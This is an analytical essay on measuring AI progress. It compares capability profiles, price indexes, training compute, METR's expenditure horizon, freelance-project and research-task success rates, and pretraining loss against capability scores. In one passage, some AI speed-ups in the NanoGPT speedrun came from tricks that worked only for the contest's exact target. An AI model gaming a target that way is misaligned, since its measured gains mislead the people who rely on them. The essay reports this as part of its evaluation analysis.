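Researchers also disagree about which abilities to include. The OECD and Google DeepMind have published different lists. In the OECD's version, experts assign the levels instead of calculating them from test results. The ADeLe Team thinks the initial choice of abilities matters little if researchers then check which ones predict real performance. But to compare models over several years, researchers would need to keep using the same list.

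### The reply from supporters of one number

Supporters of a single score can point to how similarly benchmarks rank models. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test does.

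Epoch AI acknowledges that comparing models of very different ages raises these correlations. Suppose two models from 2023 score 20% and 30% in mathematics, and 30% and 20% in writing. Two from 2026 score 80% and 90% in mathematics, and 90% and 80% in writing. In each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing, yet the correlation across all four models is 0.95.

A single number would describe the three years in this example well, because both subjects improved by 60 points and the differences within each year were only 10 points. Over a few months, however, the general improvement might be no larger than those differences, and we would need a profile to tell a broad gain from a narrow one. Profiles therefore matter most for the gradual gains between breakthroughs.

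Noise is the greatest problem over short periods, and the scores in a profile are noisier than a single combined score. If we divide 40 equally informative benchmarks into four groups of ten, each group's score has about twice the standard error of the combined score. Having more scores also produces more false alarms. Suppose a new model is no better or worse than its predecessor at anything, and each of 18 scores has a 5% chance of showing a significant change by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%.

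With 18 scores, a developer could advertise the one that rose and leave out the rest. A single index leaves less room for selective reporting and is easier to follow than 18 lines that bend at different times. Developers who publish profiles could reduce selective reporting by fixing the list of abilities in advance and reporting every score for every release. This needn't take very much testing. Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same profiles from a reduced set of questions, and *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of their scales to select small test sets.

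## The case for measuring costs and useful output

Even a profile of 18 abilities consists of scores on tests that researchers wrote for AI, and those scores can shift when the tests or the rater change. Dollars, hours of work on a particular chip and projects that a client accepts meant something before anyone used them to measure AI, and their meaning stays the same when a benchmark stops being useful. They also help people make practical decisions. A company deciding whether to hand its bookkeeping to an AI agent can use the cost of an acceptable set of accounts, but it can't do much with an ECI of 160.

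Researchers can track what a fixed level of ability costs, or how much real work AI does to an acceptable standard.

### The price of a fixed ability

In the fixed-performance method, researchers choose a level of ability, such as a score of 50% on a certain test, and each month record the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Saturated tests remain useful for this. Researchers can still use MMLU, for example, to track the price of matching GPT-4's 2023 score of 86%.

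Suppose that in January the cheapest model at the chosen level costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens on a typical task, so the task costs 20 cents. By December a newer model reaches the same level at $2 per million tokens, but it reasons longer and uses 50,000 tokens, so the task costs 10 cents. The price per token has fallen fivefold, but the price per task, which is what matters to a buyer who wants finished tasks, has only halved.

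The method measures how quickly cheaper models catch up with older ones. It can't show how far the best model has advanced, because a new ability has no earlier price to compare with.

Zhu estimates the fall in prices across the whole market, using 21,024 posted prices for text and code models. Price statisticians often follow the same product from month to month, but this works badly for AI because developers rarely change the price of an existing model much. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price. Prices for the same models fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

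To count the improvement that new models bring, Zhu fits a regression:

ln(price) = α + βθ + δₜ

Here θ is a model's capability, β is how steeply price rises with capability, α is a constant, and δₜ is the general price level in month t for a model of fixed capability. The change in δₜ equals the change in the average log price minus the value of the change in average capability. The average log price rose by 0.07 a year, while the gain in capability was worth 0.58, so:

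0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51

The price of a given capability fell by about 40% a year (e^−0.51 ≈ 0.60), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Better models account for all of this decline.

Half of the fall in the index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, although a modest fall is within the uncertainty. The best public ECI score rose by about nine points between December 2025 and June 2026, so the price of a given capability can stay flat while the best models improve quickly.

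### How fast do older models become cheap to match?

Most other estimates are far higher. Zhu compares the result with work by Appenzeller (2024), Cottier and colleagues (2025), Gundlach and colleagues (2025), Emberson and Roodman (2026) and the OECD.

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall in price each year |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Price of a fixed benchmark score | 9- to 900-fold, depending on the score |
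| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of completing tasks | About 13-fold |
| Appenzeller | Cost of a model of equal performance | About 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a fixed benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold |
| OECD | Quality-adjusted prices, including other media besides text | About 2.4-fold |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted prices of text and code models | About 1.7-fold |

Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of buyer each estimate represents. Most of the high estimates track the price of the cheapest model at each level of capability, so they describe a buyer who switches whenever a cheaper one appears. Zhu's index averages over all models on sale, including ones that few informed buyers would choose. But this can't be the full explanation, because even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell by only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year at two fixed levels of capability. The estimates also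 cover different years, and prices may have fallen fastest before 2025.

Zhu found no clear fall in the cost of a completed task, but this is weak evidence against Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold fall. Zhu had to apply token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 to every earlier month, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

A more basic difficulty is that "fixed ability" still depends on benchmarks, so adjusting prices for quality requires a capability scale with reliable steps. Measuring in dollars was supposed to avoid that requirement. Ten benchmarks link old and new models on Zhu's scale, and six of them behave differently for newer models in a way that leaked questions could explain. Excluding those six hardly changes the models' ranking but does change the distances between them. The estimated price decline then shrinks from 40%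 a year to 29%, with an interval that includes no decline.

### Why training compute is a poor measure

Researchers can also fix a level of ability and track how much computing power, or compute, developers need to train a model to reach it. Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly fall is one estimate among several. For pretraining alone, the compute needed fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. For finished models from 2023 to 2025, the estimated fall is 16-fold a year using the median across levels of ability and nearly 60-fold using a weighted average. Results for single levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold, and the twofold figure is based on two models released five weeks apart.

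Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 explain only part of the high figures. Sceptics suspected that these large models used much more compute than they needed, which would have made them easy for later developers to match. Leaving both out lowers the average from 57-fold to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold. Newer models may also be better tuned to the tests, which is harder to rule out. In addition, developers train small models on the output of large ones, and the compute counted for a small model leaves out what was used to train the large one.

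Whichever rate is right, the number of operations in a training run is a poor measure of gains in capability. Suppose a model took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2024. Two years later, a developer could match it with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations if the requirement fell threefold a year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ if it fell sixfold, or 3.9 × 10²³ if it fell 16-fold. A model trained with half the compute of its predecessor could therefore be much more capable.

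Anthropic's recent models show how far training compute and capability can diverge. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. The older trend in pretraining pointed to about 10²⁷ by 2025. The largest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶, but a chart of training compute would still have missed much of the year's progress.

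### METR's expenditure horizon

AI agents tend to find cheap improvements quickly and then stop finding more, while people make steadier progress as their budget grows. METR (July 2026) used this difference to define the expenditure horizon, the budget above which people are better value than an agent.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The contest suits this purpose because it resembles real pretraining research and its long public record gives a rough idea of how much human effort each gain took, as METR had noted in April.

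To estimate the cost of that effort, METR interviewed two leading contributors. They recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements that together saved 9.8% of the training time, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every contribution by reading its code and discussion, then raised those estimates because they had been too low for the six known cases. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

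METR then gave each of six AI models five days and up to $10,000, for both tokens and experiments, to improve a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived retesting, so their horizon was $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have gained about 1.3% for $3,300, the point where the curve for Opus 4.8 meets the human one.

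These amounts are tiny compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates went into the contest. The contest's maintainer also thought only about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5 was worth adopting. Some of the rest came from tricks that worked only for the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before the finish.

The results depend heavily on the human price, as METR shows by varying it.

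| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the price from $2,500 to $10,000 makes both horizons about four times as long. Lowering it to $1,000 cuts the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 28 and puts GPT-5.5 slightly ahead. METR thinks $2,500 is probably too low, because it leaves out most of the time people spent reading, thinking and talking about ideas. One contributor estimated that this background work took about 500 hours over a year. The true horizons, before any discount for unusable tricks, are therefore probably longer than METR's figures.

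The figures also don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. The Decoder points out that METR hadn't tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, all of which were out or about to appear. The measure could eventually stop working. If an agent becomes cheaper than people at every budget, the two curves never cross, and METR would instead have to compare how much another 1% costs with each.

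### Projects that a client would accept

Many more people pay for drawings, videos and software than want a language model that trains 1% faster. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

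In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects, or about six. In November 2026 Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and around 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The standard error of a score near 41% is about three percentage points, so chance can't explain either the rise since October 2025 or Fable 5.2's lead.

Each success is easy to interpret because a client would have paid for that work. But the collection is a fixed test, so it can saturate like any other benchmark. The percentage also gives small and large jobs equal weight.

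### Research tasks at OpenAI

Naam wants forecasters to rely more on records of everyday work than on benchmarks. These records don't depend on a fixed set of tasks. The most detailed ones come from OpenAI, where the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

OpenAI produces such figures with an AI classifier that judges whether an agent succeeded and estimates how long a person would have needed. Its September report left out cases where the outcome was uncertain, so the published success rates were too high if those cases failed more often than the rest. Tasks could also count as successful when people had stepped in to help. In the six months before the report, this happened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

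Agents are much better at some kinds of research work than at others. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

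With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose researchers delegate equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks, and agents succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the serving tasks. If monitoring grows to 70% of the tasks, the overall rate rises from 52% to 63%. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its reported gain, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The company could correct for this, and for any shift towards harder tasks, by publishing the rate for a constant mix of tasks, much as price statisticians use a constant basket of goods.

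OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Nobody had to make the trade, so these answers are weaker evidence than a price. But they reflect how much researchers value the agents' work, which a count of tasks can't, because a researcher may value one good suggestion more than a hundred routine checks.

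### Choosing better experiments

Compute can also be a unit for measuring the quality of a model's judgement. A good researcher needs fewer experiments to reach a result, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much computing time this saves. It set eight problems in AI research, such as selecting pretraining data, for models and 24 experts. Each model and expert had 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code.

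If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the final scores from the same runs doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no clear change of pace. Both can be true because progress slows during a run. Suppose an expert reaches 91% of their final score after 20 hours and spends another 20 hours on the last 9%. A model that is 10% better than the expert at every point would match the expert's final score after 20 hours. Its multiplier would be 2, although its results were only 10% better. The multiplier is therefore more useful when computing time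 is short, while the final score matters more to someone who needs the best possible result.

The tasks are easier to check than most frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. They also had another model check 540 of the submissions for originality, and it found no component new to the research literature. A model can save a lot of computing time by combining known methods well, so a high multiplier doesn't imply that it can invent new ones.

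### Do these measures arrive too late?

A model has no market price until a developer sells it, and nobody can count the work it has done until people have used it for a while. OpenAI's figures for October, for example, appeared on 18 November. By contrast, a developer can read the pretraining loss while the model is still training.

The delay is shorter inside a company, where staff often use new models before the public does. Outside testers can also work quickly if a developer gives them early access. METR's runs took five days, and TasteVal limits each run to five days. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters for research on long-term trends, but it matters much more if people want a warning before a developer finishes a model.

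### Are the gains just bought with more spending?

Agents can get better results by using more tokens, so their scores may be rising partly because of higher spending. If the tasks that agents complete become three times longer each year while the cost of completing them rises tenfold, AI is becoming less competitive with human labour.

METR's data suggest that AI hasn't become more expensive relative to human labor as time horizons have grown. Redwood Research divided the cost of an average successful AI attempt by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. At each leading model's 50% time horizon, this ratio hasn't risen from one generation to the next. Even when AI spending was limited to one thirty-second of the human cost, such as $20 for a task that a person would be paid $640 to do, time horizons doubled about every three months.

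Costs also depend on things that have little to do with capability. A developer may sell at a loss to win customers, and large buyers get discounts that don't appear in list prices. Tools also affect costs. In early trials, Jaffe and Sherburn cut their models' token costs about fivefold by making better use of stored prompts, with no change in measured performance. Testers can limit these problems by publishing the quantities behind each cost, such as tokens, chip hours and hours of human work. Anyone could then apply the same prices to every year and see how much of a fall in cost came from using fewer resources.

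### Gains below the threshold of usefulness

A client who rejects an agent's work pays nothing for it, whether it was hopeless or nearly good enough, so a count of accepted work can stay near zero for years while agents improve. Suppose a client accepts a ten-step project only if the agent gets every step right. If the chance of success at each step doubles from 30% to 60%, the agent still completes fewer than 1% of projects. If it then rises from 69% to 91.5%, the share goes from about 2.5% to 41%, roughly the rise on the Remote Labor Index in 13 months. Real projects aren't this simple, but the example shows how large gains can go unnoticed until agents are close to producing acceptable work, when even a modest gain can look enormous.

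Acceptance rates for research papers can miss progress in the same way. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both resulting papers outright. The reviewers did find some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents failed partly because they dropped those ideas too soon and didn't recover from bad choices. An agent that fixed one of these faults might still have its paper rejected, and the acceptance rate would remain zero.

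Graded scores can detect such improvement. METR's speedrun gives an agent credit for gains of a fraction of a per cent, and TasteVal scores each solution on a continuous scale. Mazeika and colleagues also have evaluators compare the work of two agents directly, which can show that one is better even when a client would reject both. For open-ended research, reviewers could grade the question, the experiments and the conclusions separately, as long as they kept the same standards from year to year.

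## Do pretraining loss and tested ability agree?

A developer can measure a model's pretraining loss before post-training begins, so loss is a valuable early measure if it tracks what the finished system can do. Kaplan checked this by comparing the losses of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's private version of Epoch AI's index. The two measures disagreed badly for several important models.

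### Anthropic's loss curve

The values below come from Kaplan's charts, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Internal models are ones that Anthropic has not released.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
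| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
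| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own test data and units, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared. Claude's losses are far below OpenAI's, but they don't show that Claude is a better predictor. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) repeats Kaplan's caveat that only the shapes are comparable.

机器之心 describes Anthropic's loss curve as dropping sharply in 2026. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. It then fell somewhat faster for released models, by 0.013 between April and the autumn. Including internal models raises the rate since April to about 0.043 a year. This exaggerates the speed-up, because the earlier points cover only released models, and Anthropic presumably had better internal ones then too. Still, loss fell by 0.013 in about three months across the three internal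 models alone, so some of the speed-up is probably real.

### Large gains at almost the same loss

The three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, yet the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. OpenAI's models differ even more.

| Model | Loss | AECI | Fall in loss since GPT-4o | Gain in AECI since GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | – | – |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | about 0 | 15.5 |
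| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 0.028 | 10 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 0.002 | 22 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 | 0.143 | 49.4 |

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough idea of how much of o3's gain the loss could account for. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, o3's 0.002 reduction in loss would have raised its score by 0.7 points, about 3% of the 22 it gained. Nearly all the rest must have come from post-training and from the extra time o3 spends reasoning before it answers.

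Loss also ranks these models in the wrong order, placing GPT-4.5 ahead of o3 even though o3 scores 12 points higher on the AECI. Anthropic's choice of private tests can't be the reason, because o3 also leads by 9.5 points on Epoch AI's public index, and the two models' 90% intervals don't overlap. Under the conversion that held when the index launched, a 9.5-point lead would mean that o3 can complete tasks almost four times as long. The public index probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, which o3's training improved most, so it may exaggerate o3's lead, but the exaggeration would have to be very large to reverse the order.

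According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore a good reason to expect a strong model, but a model with a high loss may still be strong.

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points without o3's kind of reasoning training, but we can safely credit only a small part of that gain to better pretraining. GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o, and post-training had improved in the meantime. Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained 2.9 points on its predecessor in four months with no change in loss. Nine months at that pace would bring between six and seven points, leaving three or four for GPT-4.5's better base model. This estimate is shaky because it rests on a single 2.9-point gain.

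### Does post-training only draw out what is already there?

Pachocki had acknowledged this gap before Kaplan wrote about it. If post-training only draws out abilities that pretraining created, as Pachocki argues in OpenAI's article, then GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had similar potential, and OpenAI just learned to use more of it. In that case, Kaplan's comparison shows that loss is a poor measure of finished products, and Pachocki never claimed otherwise.

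Even if loss measures a model's potential, so far it hasn't been possible to use it to estimate roughly how much potential there is. GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, but between the two models scores on the public ECI rose from 126 to 153, and METR's estimated time horizon rose roughly a hundredfold, from 3.5 minutes to about six hours. A change of tokeniser may have hidden some progress in pretraining, but GPT-4o came after that change and still scored only 129. In 2023, GPT-4's loss gave no grounds for expecting that post-training could produce a model like GPT-5.2 from a base with similar loss.

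The idea of latent ability also risks being unfalsifiable. If every gain from post-training counts as something the base model could already do in principle, no result could show that reinforcement learning taught it something new. Pachocki's account would be easier to test if it included a limit, such as the highest score that post-training could ever reach from a base model with a loss of 0.90.

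Loss does seem to track more directly the ability to do tasks without writing out reasoning. OpenAI found that models can do more tasks this way as loss falls, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts this finding. It fits how developers measure loss, since a base model has to predict each token without first working through the problem in writing. Similarly, a student's mental arithmetic indicates how good they are with numbers but can badly understate what they can do with pencil and paper.

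### Did the steep fall of 2026 appear in test scores?

Pachocki's best evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell steeply and its models became much better at mathematics and cybersecurity. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, begins his summary of the argument with a measurable number that is lower for better models. If a lower number reliably meant a better model, an unusually steep fall in loss should have produced an unusually steep rise in test scores.

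According to 机器之心, METR calculated in November that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as before, without a comparable speed-up in the ECI. Scores on Epoch AI's public index show the same pattern on a small scale. Between August and December 2025, while loss was flat, OpenAI's best score rose from 150.0 to 155.1, or about 1.2 points a month. By late April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro came out and loss had begun to fall, it had reached 161.7, a rise of about 1.5 points a month. Each of the later two scores has an interval at least four points wide, so the difference between the monthly rates could easily be noise.

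The AECI allows a longer comparison. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.141, dozens of times as much as between GPT-4o and o3. The AECI score rose by 27 points in 19 months, compared with 22 points in 11 months for the earlier step. Reinforcement learning kept improving during those 19 months, so not all of the 27 points came from pretraining.

This counts somewhat against Pachocki's expectation that, as loss nears its floor, smaller falls will bring larger leaps in intelligence. If that were already happening, test scores should have sped up even more than loss did. The indexes may miss the most important gains, since they combine existing tests, few of which resemble solving an open mathematics problem. Anthropic also has too few hard tests to measure its best models precisely. But if the indexes miss the new abilities, they can't be used to confirm that lower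 loss produced them, so anyone defending Pachocki's expectation this way needs other evidence.

The opposite mismatch occurred in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat but its ECI scores began to rise faster. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) observes that the rate of improvement about doubled around the arrival of reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes, reaching Anthropic later.

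Anthropic's speed-up has other possible causes. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR also found the company's progress on the ECI had roughly doubled since October 2025, but METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Better pretraining is a third possible cause, because Anthropic's loss fell by 0.029 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. Those models are 14 months apart, and the losses of the models in between would help show whether pretraining improved before or after scores began rising faster.

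### Why a strong correlation proves little

Anthropic's pretraining loss and AECI appear to agree very well from Fable 5 onwards. Their correlation across the seven models in the first table is −0.95, and the internal model with the lowest loss is also the most capable one that Anthropic uses.

A shared trend over time can produce such a figure by itself. Suppose that each month for a year, a company's loss falls by a fixed amount and its test scores rise by a fixed amount. Each series also has random errors about as large as one month's progress. Even if nothing connects the two series, we should expect a correlation of around −0.92.

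Comparing the sizes of the changes is a better check, and in Anthropic's data larger falls in loss don't go with larger gains in score. Loss fell by 0.002 from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 0.011 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, but the AECI rose by almost the same amount each time, 4.7 and 4.8 points. The internal models gained 6.0 points between August and September and 4.5 between September and November, although loss fell by nearly the same amount in both periods.

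Loss and tested ability agree better when the models compared are from the same month, which removes much of the effect of time. In August 2026, Anthropic's internal model had a loss 0.010 lower than Fable 5.1's and an AECI 1.2 points higher. In September, the internal model had a loss 0.012 lower than Opus 5.5's and an AECI 4.4 points higher.

In both comparisons, the model with the lower loss scores higher. But a released model has usually been finished for a while, so the internal models probably also had newer post-training. The lead in AECI was more than three times as large in September as in August, though the advantage in loss was almost the same, so loss is a weak guide to how much better the next model will be. The AECI's margin of error could account for some of the difference between the two leads.

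### An experiment that could separate the causes

The fairer test gives base models with different losses the same post-training. OpenAI's older models already provide three of the four results needed for a simple version of it. The table uses their AECI scores and is based on the assumption that o3's base was much like GPT-4o's, which their nearly equal losses support.

| Base model | Ordinary post-training | o3's reasoning training |
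|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | 127 (GPT-4o) | 149 (o3) |
| Loss of 0.876 | 137 (GPT-4.5) | Unknown |

The missing result is the score GPT-4.5's base would reach with o3's reasoning training. If the gains from better pretraining and reasoning training add up, it should be about 159, which is GPT-4.5's 137 plus the 22 points that separate o3 from GPT-4o. A much higher score would support Pachocki, because it would mean a stronger base gains more from the same reasoning training. A score near 149 would suggest that the stronger base hardly matters once a model has learned to reason.

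GPT-5.5 can't fill the gap, even though it is a reasoning model with a loss close to GPT-4.5's. It came out a year after o3, so its score also reflects what OpenAI learned about post-training in that year.

A full experiment would need more base models, because with only two, a sudden jump in ability would look the same as a steady slope. Several would need to fall on each side of 0.8, the level below which Pachocki says transformative abilities emerged. The researchers would also have to choose the test problems in advance, including some open mathematics problems.

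"The same post-training" is hard to define for models of different sizes. Larger models usually have lower losses, but they also use more computing power for each attempt at a task. Researchers can give every model the same number of attempts, in which case the larger ones use more computing power, or the same computing power, in which case the larger ones get less practice. They could avoid the problem by using base models of one size that differ in the quality of their training data, or by saving copies of a single model at several points during pretraining. However, developers normally reduce the size of the training adjustments towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, so an early copy that hadn't been through this stage would look worse than it should.

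Anthropic has done something similar with its recent models. It post-trained Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in the same round, each on a larger and stronger base than the one before, and Kaplan used them to compare how often models misbehave. They could also be used to compare loss with capability scores. Fable 5.2's loss is 0.006 lower than Opus 5.5's and its AECI is 2.0 points higher. This is the expected direction, but the difference is too small to rely on. Anthropic could show how much a better base adds when post-training is nearly the same by publishing losses and scores for all four models, since Haiku and Sonnet would extend the range.

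## Can these scales tell a leap from steady progress?

In 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell several times as fast as before, while ECI scores rose at close to their usual pace. It is hard to decide which measure better describes AI progress, because when a scale's steps are not equal, the same history can look like steady progress or an acceleration.

### One history, two curves

Suppose a developer releases three models a year apart, and they score 130, 140 and 150. Someone else converts the scores into a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 10 points:

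converted value = 2^((score − 130) / 10)

| Release | Original score | Gain | Converted value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 130 | – | 1 | – |
| A year later | 140 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Two years later | 150 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The original scores follow a straight line, while the converted values curve upwards, with the second gain twice the first. Both scales put the models in the same order, and converting between them loses no information, so no test result can show which is right. Taking logarithms of the original scores would instead make progress seem to slow down.

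METR's time horizon and the ECI differ in roughly this way. Treating hours as amounts of capability leads to odd conclusions. METR's corrected estimates are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks later. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than the previous total of 293, so those ten weeks would count for more than all earlier progress in AI. If we count doublings instead, the gain is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

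The ECI's equal steps aren't enough to distinguish a leap from steady progress, because they depend on Epoch AI's choice of an S-shaped curve. When Ho and colleagues compared that curve with a straight line, it predicted scores no better.

Stretching a scale doesn't affect claims that depend only on which scores are higher and when they appeared. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max matched GPT-5.2's ECI score a little over five months after GPT-5.2 came out, and that would still be true if the scale were stretched. Claims about speed can change, because they also depend on the distances between scores.

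### An earlier dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers have argued about the choice of scale before. In 2022 they listed tasks on which small language models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and called the abilities emergent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often made the improvement look sudden.

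If a model has the same independent chance, p, of getting each digit of a five-digit sum right, its chance of passing a test that requires all five digits to be right is p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1% |
| 55% | 5% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 85% | 44% |
| 100% | 100% |

The first column rises by 15 points at every step. The second rises by 4 points at the first step and by 56 at the last, so a graph of whole answers would seem to show a sudden new ability.

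Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic by GPT-3 models according to how far each answer was from the correct text, and the improvement became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of apparent emergent abilities occurred under just two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them in a similarly strict way.

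Their argument explains how steady improvement can produce a jump on a graph, but the jump may still matter in practice. For example, a bank can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct. Continuous scoring also doesn't remove every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2024 that, even with such scoring, models stayed at chance level on some tests until their pretraining loss fell below a certain point. This gives some support to Pachocki's idea that abilities can emerge at particular losses, but it doesn't test his claim about losses below 0.8 on OpenAI's code.

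### Do hours settle the question?

A common reply to the stretching argument is to choose units that mean something outside the tests, such as hours, dollars or accepted projects. Someone who buys programming by the hour has a reason to count a 12-hour task as twice a six-hour one. Such units can measure the value or amount of work, but they don't show that each extra hour requires an equal improvement in the AI system.

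Human working time may rise much faster than difficulty. A student might recall the product of 7 and 8 in a second, yet need weeks with a textbook to solve an examination problem that a specialist finishes in an hour. If each extra unit of difficulty doubles the time people need, a model that can handle one more unit every year will have a time horizon that doubles every year. The exponential curve would then partly reflect how human working time rises with difficulty, even if the model's ability rose in a straight line.

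Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the link between time and difficulty in October 2026. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the relation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

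Here p is the system's chance of success, t is the human time, α is the system's ability, and β controls how strongly difficulty reduces success. The function f converts human time into difficulty and is the same for all 26 systems. It is a straight line in METR's version and a flexible rising curve in the new one.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A task that takes a person half an hour is therefore, on average, not much harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases that look equally large on METR's logarithmic graph. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, each increase would count as about a year of progress.

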